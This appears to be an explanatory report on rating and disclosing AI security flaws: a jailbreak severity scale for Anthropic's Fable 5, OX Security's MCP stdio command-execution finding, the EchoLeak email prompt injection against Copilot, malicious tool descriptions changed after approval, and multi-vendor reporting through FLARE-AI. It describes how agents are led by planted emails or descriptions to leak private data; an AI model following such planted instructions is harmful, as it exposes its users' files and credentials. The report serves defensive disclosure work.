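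The comparison with other models comes from Anthropic alone. The company says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were among the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also names eight models that it says could match Fable 5 on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. It doesn't say how many times it ran each one, so the list could include both a model that succeeded once in fifty runs and one that succeeded every time, which would be much more useful to an attacker. Nobody else appears to have published a rerun, which would be the most useful independent check.

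If Anthropic's comparison is right, the new classifier helped settle the dispute more than it hindered attackers, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same code.

One outside test looked at Fable 5's guardrails more broadly. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The corresponding numbers were 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The drop supports Anthropic's claim that its guardrails had improved, but the 11 that still worked make it less surprising that Amazon bypassed them. The count doesn't show how dangerous any of the 11 were, and 0DIN has a commercial interest in the subject.

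### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. When it restored Fable 5, it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two measure how soon it could lead to real attacks.

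| Axis | Question | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | One vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
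| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy that it might as well be |

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) adds the middle case for discoverability, a technique that testers could find with standard effort.

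Capability gain is about skill in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using language models. A jailbreak could therefore add a lot to what an expert attacker can do but take weeks of careful prompting to use. A jailbreak scores lower for capability gain if an attacker needs expertise to sort through the output, for example to pick out five real vulnerabilities from a hundred supposed ones.

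The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). According to Mitchell, for instance, a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is critical, while a harmless SQL injection example of the sort found in common tutorials is informational.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, which fits reasonably well with adding scores. If each extra point multiplies the risk by some factor, adding points multiplies those factors together. The exception is a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new, which is harmless however many people know about it but could still score 0 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when capability gain is zero and assigns CJS-0.

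The rater may use judgement to raise the calculated level but never to lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a high score. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise the level: the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed problems.

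### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library, became public in December 2021. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to make it find this flaw, and rates how serious the jailbreak would be at different times.

For the 2021 versions, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell. The jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into servers around the world before their owners knew about the flaw, so its capability gain is high. A technique that finds only this flaw would score zero for breadth, but a rater could still call it critical because Log4Shell is the kind of output that justifies raising the level by judgement.

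Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same answer from the same model no longer gives attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Capability gain is zero, so scoring stops there and the jailbreak's rating drops to CJS-0.

This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first this week, but a level without a date can mislead. A jailbreak rated CJS-3 in March may deserve CJS-0 by December. The floor rule wouldn't prevent this, because it forbids lowering a level by judgement but not recalculating it against newer tools. A developer that took nine months to fix the jailbreak could then truthfully report that it was no longer serious.

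### Problems with the scale

The score depends partly on whether the researcher has published the technique. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, and a secret jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 2 for ease and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 7. If the researcher publishes the technique, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 11. The increase is justified, because more people can now use the jailbreak. But a researcher who keeps the technique secret, as developers ask, gets a lower rating and perhaps a slower repair. It would be better to calculate the score for both the current situation and the situation after publication, and to use the second score when agreeing an embargo.

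The draft is also ambiguous about how to score the discoverability of an easy technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret. The technique could score zero because it is secret, or full marks because it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. Amazon's technique was arguably such a case until Anthropic outlined it in its public statement of 12 June. Full marks seem right, since others could find the technique on their own.

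The choice of baseline can matter even more. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, Amazon's finding has zero capability gain and rates CJS-0, even though the technique was easy and worked on more than one vulnerability. If those models proved noticeably less reliable than Fable 5, capability gain would be at least 1, and the other three scores would count. Whoever chooses the comparison models and the number of tries each one gets can therefore largely determine the level.

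Baselines also tend to rise as companies release more capable models and people remove the guardrails from open-weight ones, so a jailbreak that unlocks the same help on another model scores lower. Anthropic's comparison models included its own Opus 4.8. A developer could in principle make its newest model's jailbreaks look less serious by having released an older model with weaker guardrails. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the comparison also included GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which come from other companies, but a shared standard should probably require at least one comparison model from another developer.

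These choices matter more because the developer grades its own product. The floor rule limits what the developer can do after calculating the score, but not how it picks the four numbers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers contest the severity of outsiders' findings. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, compares the arrangement to software vendors running their own scoring system, and would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. Its author has a stake in who does the work, as a founding member of OWASP's competing project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, but his point about credibility still holds. CNAS would have government agencies do the rating, though Warner's remarks show that some people would distrust their ratings too.

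Resilient Cyber also criticises the scale for leaving out where the jailbroken model is in use. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot and the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers would get the same level, even though the second could do far more damage. CVSS scores have a similar gap. On their own, they don't show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed, and according to the newsletter, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on them. A deployer should likewise treat a CJS level as only one input. For the employer in the payroll example, whether the agent can open the payroll folder matters at least as much.

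### Other ways to rate a bypass

CNAS proposes rating jailbreaks on four axes. Universality is whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that an agent carries out alone. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting help is compared with what people could already get. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

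"Unlocks" is close to Anthropic's "capability gain", and "diffusion" largely overlaps with "discoverability" and "ease of weaponization". The main addition is "depth", which matters because an attacker may need a model's help over hundreds of steps, and a jailbreak that works for one answer may fail on the next. According to Anthropic documentation cited by CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours but took days to extend the jailbreak to longer agent tasks. Anthropic's scale doesn't score that difference separately.

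CNAS would have officials choose a response by considering its axes together rather than adding them up. This avoids a misleading total but leaves more room for argument. Responses would range from patching the jailbreak, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off the public. In June the government in effect chose to limit access by nationality, but because Anthropic couldn't verify nationality, the public lost access completely.

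Microsoft's severity table instead rates a prompt injection by what it does to another customer, and gives no security rating to one that only influences the model's output. This works well for Microsoft's security staff, who have to protect customers' accounts. But the table can't rank two jailbreaks that each help their own user with an attack, even if the help they give is very different.

0DIN scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* lists three considerations: how many models and vendors the jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the results are. Anthropic's four axes don't include the number of vendors, which matters a lot to someone deciding whom to warn.

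### One finding under four schemes

Suppose a researcher publishes a jailbreak of one company's coding agent. It gets the agent to write working attack code for any of 50 publicly known flaws, usually on the first try, and it keeps working throughout a day-long task. Vendors have already patched all 50. Two older models from other companies will write the same code without a jailbreak. The researcher tested only on their own account and computer. The four schemes would probably rate this finding as follows.

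| Scheme | Facts that matter most | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Older models can do the same | CJS-0 |
| CNAS | The jailbreak lasts through long tasks and is public, but the help is already available | High for depth and diffusion, middling for universality, low for unlocks, no total |
| Microsoft | No other customer loses data or control | A content problem, with no security rating |
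| 0DIN | One vendor, one subject, fairly dangerous results | Low to middling |

A developer using Anthropic's scale could leave this jailbreak until last. Given the same facts, an official using CNAS's axes might ask for it to be fixed quickly, because anyone can run it for a whole day without supervision.

Suppose a more careful test finds that the older models can write code for only 40 of the 50 flaws. On Anthropic's scale, capability gain might rise from 0 to 1. With 3 for breadth and 4 each for ease and discoverability, the total would be 12 out of 16, again assuming that each axis runs from 0 to 4. The other ten flaws, which already have patches, would move the jailbreak from the bottom level to one well above it. CNAS's profile would hardly change, and Microsoft's rating wouldn't change at all.

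Microsoft would raise its rating to the highest level if an outsider could plant the same instructions in a file that the agent reads and use them to take another customer's data without the victim clicking anything. The top rating would apply even if every rival agent had the same weakness, because that wouldn't reduce the victim's loss.

Anyone who publishes a rating for a jailbreak like this should therefore include the score on each axis, the date, the models used for comparison and the number of runs per model. Then a company using a different scheme can work out its own rating, and a researcher who disagrees can rerun the part that decided the result.

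## Handling a security report about a tool that agents use

A maintainer can use a severity rating to decide how quickly to act on a report, but with agent tools, working out who should act is often harder. One group may maintain the tool server, another the library it depends on and a third the protocol, while another company sells the agent. This became a problem in 2026, when OX Security, a software security company, reported a dangerous default in MCP's official libraries and Anthropic replied that the libraries were working as intended.

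### Reproducing the failure safely

After acknowledging the report, the maintainer should build a disposable copy of the setup with the same versions of the agent, library and tool server. The copy should hold invented invoices and salaries, use dummy passwords and have no network access beyond what the test needs. Reports about agent tools often involve running commands or sending files, so a test on a real system can cause the damage the researcher is warning about. OX ran commands on six live platforms to show that its findings applied there, but a maintainer can get the same evidence from a copy.

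Testing the tool before the agent saves time. For the payroll theft, the maintainer would send the file tool the same request the agent sent, with no model involved. If the tool returns the forbidden file, it has an ordinary coding error that will recur on every try, and there is no need to debate how often the model follows instructions in a planted email. If the tool rejects the request, the maintainer can reconnect the model and count how often the attack succeeds.

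The maintainer should also compare the agent's settings before and after the test. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes a flaw in Windsurf, a coding assistant, that could leave a malicious tool server in the user's settings. Updating Windsurf might fix the flaw without removing a server that an attacker had already added.

### Finding the layer at fault

The fault can lie in any of five layers, and the maintainer can usually find which one by changing one layer at a time and repeating the test.

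| Layer | Evidence that the fault is there | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Separate libraries that follow the specification correctly all fail in the same way | The specification's maintainers |
| Library | Unrelated tools built on one library fail, but work with another library | The library's maintainers |
| Tool server | A direct call to the tool fails with no model involved | The tool's maintainer |
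| Agent | The tool does what the agent asks, but the agent let a stranger decide what to ask for | The agent's developer |
| Deployer's settings | The failure disappears under the recommended settings | Whoever runs the installation |

Several layers can be at fault at once. In the payroll theft, the deployer's settings may also have contributed if the administrator ran the file tool under an account that could read payroll. Maintainers who find a fault in their own layer should fix it without waiting for others to acknowledge faults in theirs.

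The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists threat categories that help with this sorting. One covers failures to check input, which a maintainer can usually fix in a single component. Another covers failures to distinguish input from instructions, the weakness behind prompt injection. A separate category covers badly designed trust boundaries and privileges, which are the most likely to end in a dispute because several parties have to agree on who was supposed to trust whom.

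The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers have a sensible process for handling flaws in their own software development kits (SDKs). According to MCP's *Security Policy*, researchers should report a flaw privately on the affected SDK's GitHub page. That SDK's maintainers then check whether the official SDKs for other programming languages share the flaw, so that all the fixes and advisories can be released together. If the flaw is in the specification itself, they raise it with the specification's maintainers. A Security Interest Group directs questions that don't fit any single SDK, and MCP also has a working group on transports (the methods of connecting to a tool), whose responsibilities include isolating local servers.

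A flaw in the Python library let a client with valid credentials send messages into another client's session if it knew that session's ID, because the library did not check who had created the session. *NIXPKGS-2026-2299*, an entry in the security tracker of the Linux distribution NixOS, lists version 1.27.2 as the fix. The library was clearly at fault, since an application could follow the library's documentation and still be exposed.

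The project's *Security Policy* for its reference servers is less satisfactory. It describes the servers as teaching examples that aren't ready for production, and doesn't accept vulnerability reports about them. But developers copy examples, and flaws in the reference Git server became public in January 2026. Even if a project doesn't want to treat its examples as products, it still needs a place for people to report unsafe practices in them that developers might copy.

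### OX's report and the replies

OX's finding concerned stdio, MCP's method for connecting to a tool server on the same computer. The application reads a configuration that names a command, runs the command to start the server, and exchanges messages with the server through its standard input and output. An attacker who can change the configuration can run any command with the application's privileges, and so read its stored passwords, databases and chat histories. The library can't reject a command in advance for failing to start a real MCP server, because the only way to check is to run it.

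OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own product for securing MCP. It quotes Anthropic's reply that stdio's design "does represent a secure default". The quotation became public through OX. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* noted that Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected", and that the company did not respond to its request for comment.

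Anthropic then revised its security policy to advise developers to use MCP adapters, especially stdio ones, "with caution". The flyingpenguin post doesn't date the change but places it after OX's first report, so it came between 7 January and OX's publication on 15 April. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* adds that the revised guidance made developers responsible for securing their own code. OX told Anthropic that it intended to publish, and says the company did not object.

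By then OX Security had made more than 30 disclosures to projects that use MCP. The summary table in its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* covered ten products with CVE identifiers. In late August 2026 the table still listed only three as patched.

| Status | Products |
|---|---|
| Patched | LiteLLM, Bisheng, DocsGPT |
| Warning added | Upsonic |
| Reported, with no fix listed | GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz, Windsurf |

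Some of the six may have released fixes that OX did not record. In a separate advisory, OX lists CVE identifiers for two more products, Flowise and LangBot. It also credits Letta with patching its own hosted service, although that flaw had no identifier.

Many other recipients rejected the report. OX names 13 projects, including Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and tools from Amazon and Nvidia. It sorts their reasons into three groups. Some said their product is meant to let users run code. Others said they only supply the connection, and developers who use it must secure their own applications. The rest run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't reach other users' data. OX accepts that a sandbox protects the data, but replies that an attacker could still use the vendor's computers to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the source of other attacks.

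Google, as flyingpenguin quotes it, called the problem in its Gemini command-line agent a known issue and planned neither a CVE identifier nor an early fix. This is more useful than answering "by design", because Google admits there is something to fix.

### What the 150 million downloads count

OX claims that the flaw affects a supply chain with more than 150 million downloads. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, and other outlets repeated the figure. It appears to combine three packages. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic's Python library had 73 million downloads, LiteLLM 57 million and FastMCP 22 million, a total of 152 million.

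Download counts are a poor estimate of how many installations an attacker could enter. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. Someone who installs FastMCP may be counted twice, because it depends on Anthropic's library and may download that too. Most importantly, an application is exposed to strangers only if they can influence the command it runs, and many people use stdio to start a server they chose themselves.

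The server counts are more relevant. OX found 7,374 vulnerable servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and extrapolated to an estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in all. Even the smaller number would justify urgent repairs, because a successful attack could give someone control of the server.

### Fixing the library or the applications

There is a good case for Anthropic's position, because a local launcher has to run commands. MCP users start servers written in many programming languages, including servers they have just written themselves, and a library can't distinguish an unfamiliar legitimate program from a malicious one. An application that lets someone choose the command is letting that person run programs, so the application has to control who may choose. LangChain and FastMCP gave OX much the same answer, and the Model Context Protocol's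 security guidance describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable".

Some of OX's own cases support this view. LangFlow, which people use to build agents, let visitors without an account supply the command. Flyingpenguin counts 915 copies on the public internet, and concedes that this could look like a configuration failure, since LangFlow is a tool for local use. An application that gives strangers this much control would still be at fault even if MCP changed.

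OX replied that so many teams made the same mistake that it can't be only their fault. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers told ITPro. They argued that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix a danger in an official library. Arithmetic supports this, because if 200 projects each had a 90% chance of adding adequate checks, about 20 would still be exposed. OX also needed more than 30 disclosures to get only some of the projects fixed, whereas a safer default would need one decision and a release for each official library.

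The strength of this argument depends on what the library could do. OX proposed four changes, which differ widely in what they would achieve.

| Proposal | Benefit | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Launch only servers described in a prepared file, called a manifest | A stranger can't supply a new command while the application is running | An attacker who can edit the manifest can still choose the command, and applications that let users add servers freely would break |
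| Allow only approved commands by default | It blocks the most obvious abuse | An approved program may itself be able to run other programs |
| Require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using changeable arguments | Developers have to make a deliberate choice, which reviewers can search for | Some developers will switch it on without thinking |
| Make marketplaces verify developers and require signed manifests | Malicious servers become easier to trace | Applications that accept commands from strangers remain exposed |

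Flowise had already tried the second approach by restricting which commands users could run, but OX got past the restriction. Flyingpenguin treats this as proof that developers can't protect themselves, but it is also evidence against OX's proposed allowlist, which could fail in the same way if Anthropic put it in the library. VentureBeat reports a similar objection, that cleaning the input centrally would either break stdio or move the problem elsewhere.

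The "dangerous mode" switch seems the best of the four options. It would not affect ordinary local use, but a developer who passes a visitor's input to the launcher would have to notice the risk. Anthropic could add it without conceding that the current behaviour is a vulnerability. The applications would still need their own fixes, and it was right to give them CVE identifiers, because LiteLLM users, for example, need to know which version is safe.

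OX overstates how quickly a central fix would work when it claims that a change to the official libraries would instantly protect every project built on them. Each project would first have to adopt the new library and release an update, and then its users would have to install it. Applications that require a specific version of the library could stay on the old one for years. A central fix would still take less work than hundreds of separate ones.

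VentureBeat noted that in December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic still has great influence over the protocol, but a researcher who wants it changed now also has to persuade the project's other maintainers.

By late August 2026, OX still considered the root cause unaddressed. The published policy in July still treated a local server and the application that starts it as trusting each other. Forkast's *MCP ships 40 CVEs into a protocol about to lock them in* reports that the US National Security Agency flagged stdio as a structural risk in May, and did so again jointly with CISA in June. If so, OX has some official support for its diagnosis, though not necessarily for any of its four remedies.

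### What a documented warning achieves

A warning can make clear which protections a library provides. The MCP policy states that "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox", which is a good limitation statement because developers can tell from it that they have to isolate untrusted servers themselves. The policy explains that a malicious server can already run code because the application started it, so a report that such a server can crash the application is out of scope.

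The advice to use stdio "with caution" is much weaker because it doesn't specify what developers should avoid. The following wording would be more useful.

> Anyone who can change this command or its arguments can run any program with your application's privileges. Visitors, web pages and a model's output should not be able to set the command or its arguments. Servers you did not write should run in a sandbox.

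Even this version of the warning wouldn't change any existing code, and a developer who installed the library last year has no reason to reread its security policy. It also wouldn't help people who use the finished application and don't know what stdio is. A maintainer who chooses a warning over a fix should therefore send it directly to the projects that depend on the library, and check later whether they changed anything.

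Warnings at the moment of use reach more people. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) set out a rule that MCP has since adopted as final. An application that offers one-click installation of local servers must show the user the entire command, warn that it may be dangerous, let the user cancel, and wait for explicit approval. This is an improvement on running the command silently.

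Delimarsky acknowledges that people may still approve malicious commands, and that attackers can make a command look legitimate. Most users can't judge a long command, and those who install tools often will get used to clicking "approve". The consent rule also covers only one-click installation, so it can't help when the application runs overnight on a server with nobody there to read the dialogue box. Sandboxing would limit the damage in both cases, but MCP's guidance only recommends sandboxing, while it requires consent.

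The disagreement over coding assistants is about how much protection a user's approval provides. Cursor told OX that its behaviour was by design because the user has to accept any change to the configuration file. OX objects that users may accept without knowing what the change does. Of the assistants OX tested, only Windsurf received a CVE identifier from this research, because planted text could change its configuration and run commands without a click. That is a reasonable criterion for assigning a CVE identifier, but it doesn't justify the other vendors leaving their approval dialogues unchanged.

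### EchoLeak, which Microsoft could fix alone

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider could email an employee and get Copilot to leak internal data the employee could access, without the employee clicking on anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers by May and published CVE-2025-32711 in June, rating it critical. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers and that nobody needed to install anything.

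Microsoft ran the assistant and the servers, so it could fix the product itself. MCP's maintainers can't fix LiteLLM or Windsurf. The two companies also had different reasons to accept a report, because EchoLeak crossed a boundary that Microsoft had promised customers it would enforce, while Anthropic had never promised that stdio would restrict commands.

Microsoft controlled the whole service but still needed several months to fix the flaw, and the fix stopped the reported attack without ending prompt injection in Copilot. Customers had no patch to install, but the CVE identifier was still useful because the public record gave them a name and a date. A company that kept sensitive files where Copilot could access them could ask Microsoft about that period or examine its own logs. When vendors repair hosted agents silently, customers don't know to make these checks.

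### What changes when the tool's user is an agent

A warning in the release notes of a tool that agents use can go unread even if every installation is exposed. People who use ordinary software sometimes see an update notice or read that a program is unsafe, but an agent calling a file tool does neither. The employee who gave the agent its task may not know that the tool exists, and the administrator who installed it may have left the company.

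Software outside the model should block the vulnerable version and alert a person. A warning in the tool's description, the part of the model's input that explains what the tool does and when to call it, is not an adequate substitute. A model might follow a line such as "do not use this version", but it might also ignore it, and the administrator would still not know about the flaw.

Tool descriptions are part of the model's input, so attackers can also use them against an agent. Christian Schneider explains in *Why MCP security is different* that a server can show a harmless description when the user approves it and a malicious one later. The agent may then follow the new description and hand over private data, using tools that the user had permitted for something else. He cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP applications don't ask for approval again when a description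 changes. A remote server's operator can change the description at any time, without the user installing anything.

The maintainer should keep a record of every description the tool has used and include any changes to it in the advisory. An agent's developer can store a fingerprint of the approved text (a short code that changes if any character does) and ask the user to approve the description again if the fingerprint no longer matches. Maintainers should also avoid needless edits, because frequent approval requests would annoy users.

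Permissions can outlast the task that needed them. The administrator may have given the email agent an access token, a digital key that lets it open mail without a password. The token can remain valid after the agent finishes or the maintainer repairs the tool, so installing the fixed version won't lock out an attacker who has already copied it.

Broad tokens make this worse. MCP's security guidance warns that revoking a token with wide privileges disrupts everything that relies on it. A company that gave one token access to mail, invoices and payments will hesitate to revoke it over a flaw in the invoice tool. If it had a separate token for each, it could revoke the invoice token and keep paying its suppliers.

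### Writing an advisory that software can read

An administrator who runs 40 tools can't read every project's news page, but can have a scanner compare the tools' version numbers with a list of known flaws each night. This works only if each tool's maintainer publishes the affected versions in a standard format. OSV's *CVE-2026-52869*, the record for the session flaw in MCP's Python library, links the CVE identifier to the project's advisory, the fixed release and the code changes. The NixOS tracker separately recorded the same flaw, so people who get the library through that Linux distribution can learn of it there.

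OX's MCP advisory shows why consistent details matter. It lists Flowise's affected versions as ">3.1.0", which means every version after 3.1.0. If OX meant that 3.1.0 contained the fix, a scanner following the notation would flag safe versions and pass the vulnerable ones. Other entries list the "latest" version as affected, which becomes wrong with the next release. OX's summary table also gives Jaaz the same CVE identifier as Bisheng, but the advisory gives Jaaz a different one. An automated scanner probably wouldn't spot these problems, though a person might.

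For the file tool's loose check, the maintainer could publish the following information, with invented version numbers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | 1.0.0 to 2.4.1, inclusive |
| Fixed version | 2.4.2 |
| Effect | An agent can read files outside the permitted folder |
| Who is exposed | Anyone who runs the tool under an account that can open other folders |
| Temporary protection | Run the tool under an account that can open only the accounts folder |
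| Change to the tool's description | None |
| Credentials to replace | Any stored in files that the account could open |
| How to confirm the repair | Restart the tool and check that it reports version 2.4.2 |

The last four entries matter more for agents than for most software. They would let an administrator limit the harm before installing the fix, and then deal with whatever an attacker may already have taken. The notice can leave out how to get past the check. The maintainer can share that privately with other maintainers, who may have made the same mistake.

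### Recalling a vulnerable tool

While writing the fix, the maintainer should give operators a way to reduce the risk. For stdio, operators can stop visitors from changing the configuration, take the application off the public internet or run it in a sandbox. If none of these is practical, they should switch the tool off, because a stranger controlling the accounts server is much worse than an agent being unable to save invoices for two days.

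The release may need to fix more than the code. If the flaw let someone add a tool server, the new version should list the configured servers and ask the administrator to confirm each one. The maintainer should also test the patch against variations of the reported attack, since OX's success against Flowise shows that blocking one obvious route isn't enough.

A registry is a catalogue from which people and applications install tools. If a tool is vulnerable but not malicious, its registry should block the affected versions and point users to the fixed one. If the tool is malicious, the registry should remove it completely and keep a public notice under its name, so that nobody else can reuse the name and operators can find out what happened. Registries need to be able to remove malicious tools because such tools can get in. OX got a malicious test server into nine of the 11 registries it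 tried. Removal prevents only new installations, so copies already on people's machines keep running until someone or something stops them.

**Credentials.** The operator should list every token, password and key that the tool could reach, cancel them and issue replacements with narrower permissions. The safest order is to stop the tool, cancel the old credentials, install the fix and only then supply new ones. If the operator replaces a password while the vulnerable version is still running, an attacker can steal the new one as well. The operator should also review what the old credentials did while the tool was exposed, because an attacker may have used them to copy files before they were cancelled.

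**Direct notice.** A company with customer accounts can email the administrators responsible for affected installations. The email should address them by role as well as by name, since people change jobs, and state the required action in the first sentence. An open-source maintainer often has no list of users, but can contact the projects and registries that distribute the tool. For remote tools, the maintainer can also refuse connections from vulnerable versions after a stated date. The refusal should reach the operator's monitoring system, because if only the agent receives the error message, it may try another tool.

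**Checking installations.** Downloads of the new version don't show that people have stopped using the old one. Even after an update is installed, a long-running agent may keep the old code in memory until somebody restarts it. Suppose a maintainer knows of 1,000 installations, and after a month 700 report the fixed version, 200 report a vulnerable one and 100 report nothing. The maintainer can count only the 700 as fixed, and should contact the owners of the other 300 again before closing the report. Public scans can help find exposed machines whose owners never registered, but they will miss those inside company networks.

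## Telling other vendors and deciding when to publish

Fixing a flaw in one tool doesn't protect the users of other tools that have the same flaw. Whoever found the flaw has to tell the other vendors, and everyone involved has to agree on when to tell the public.

### Working out whom to tell

Suppose a researcher finds that one planted email makes office agents from three companies send files to a stranger. The agents share no code, so each company has to find its own fix.

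1. **Test.** The researcher tries the technique on other companies' products, using their own accounts and invented files. If a company's rules forbid this, the researcher tells it that its product may be vulnerable and lets its staff run the test.
2. **Report.** The researcher writes to every affected vendor on the same day, provided that no confidentiality agreement forbids it.
3. **Embargo.** The vendors agree on one publication date. If one of them announces its fix early, attackers can study the announcement and try the technique on the others.
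4. **Coordination.** If necessary, the researcher asks a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help.
5. **Publication.** The vendors and the researcher publish together, or publish a limited notice if some products still have no fix.

Reporting to many vendors takes a lot of time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could mean a day or more of filling in forms. OX Security made more than 30 separate disclosures about MCP.

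Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. If every recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the report during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with three recipients and 22% with twelve. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) therefore treats adding each recipient as a separate decision. The sender would need some evidence that the recipient is affected, a verified contact address, and approval from the vendor or coordinator. This rule is especially sensible for dangerous jailbreaks, because a leaked one can be used immediately.

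### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an open-source system that lets a researcher fill in one form and send it to several organisations. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues audited 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and public incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Nine offered a route to public disclosure, and eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations.

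The last figure doesn't measure how often companies share reports, because a company can have a process for sharing and seldom use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's bug bounty form to 53 on one run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or planned to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what to handle first.

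Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and HackerOne. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, the FLARE-AI form has six compulsory fields and up to 30 in total, and shows only the questions relevant to each case.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing such material can be illegal even when it is kept as evidence. The other two answers determine which questions follow. The required fields cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact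 and the time. The optional fields include an identifier for the conversation in which the flaw appeared.

For the planted email, the researcher would answer "no", "yes" and "no", name the three agents, and describe what happened. FLARE-AI then produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the products named. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its servers, which is a good choice because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract thieves.

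Researchers can report a vulnerability through VINCE, CERT/CC's case management system. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists from CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team will review each report. If they think it is warranted, they will coordinate disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their products. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes. Their help would be most useful to a lone researcher for reaching companies further down the supply chain, which may use a vulnerable model without advertising it.

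When FLARE-AI launched as a public demo on 1 July 2026, it delivered reports only to "a few organizations", Zhu and colleagues wrote, although the paper describes a choice of dozens of recipients. If a researcher selects any other organisation, the demo adds it to a list, and the researcher has to send the report. Anyone with an urgent finding should download the report file, send it directly to the vendors and make sure that a person has received it.

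There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to faster repairs. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found, and their comments improved the form, but Longpre and colleagues left measuring reporting rates and repair times to future work. A standard form also can't make developers act on the reports they receive. If a jailbreak gets a model to help with a pathogen, it would be safer to choose the recipients by hand and leave out the prompt until a named staff member asks for it.

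### Sharing agreements and clearinghouses

The largest developers can warn each other privately under an information-sharing agreement brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to share jailbreak data and defences regularly under the agreement, and to publish how much they use it. The agreement does little for companies outside the Forum, such as a small company that sells an email agent, or for a researcher who wants to know whether a warning reached everyone.

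Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would accept reports year-round from researchers whose identity it had checked, and grade them against one rubric. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on how often each model was jailbroken and how long fixes took. It could also host shared data for developers to train their classifiers on.

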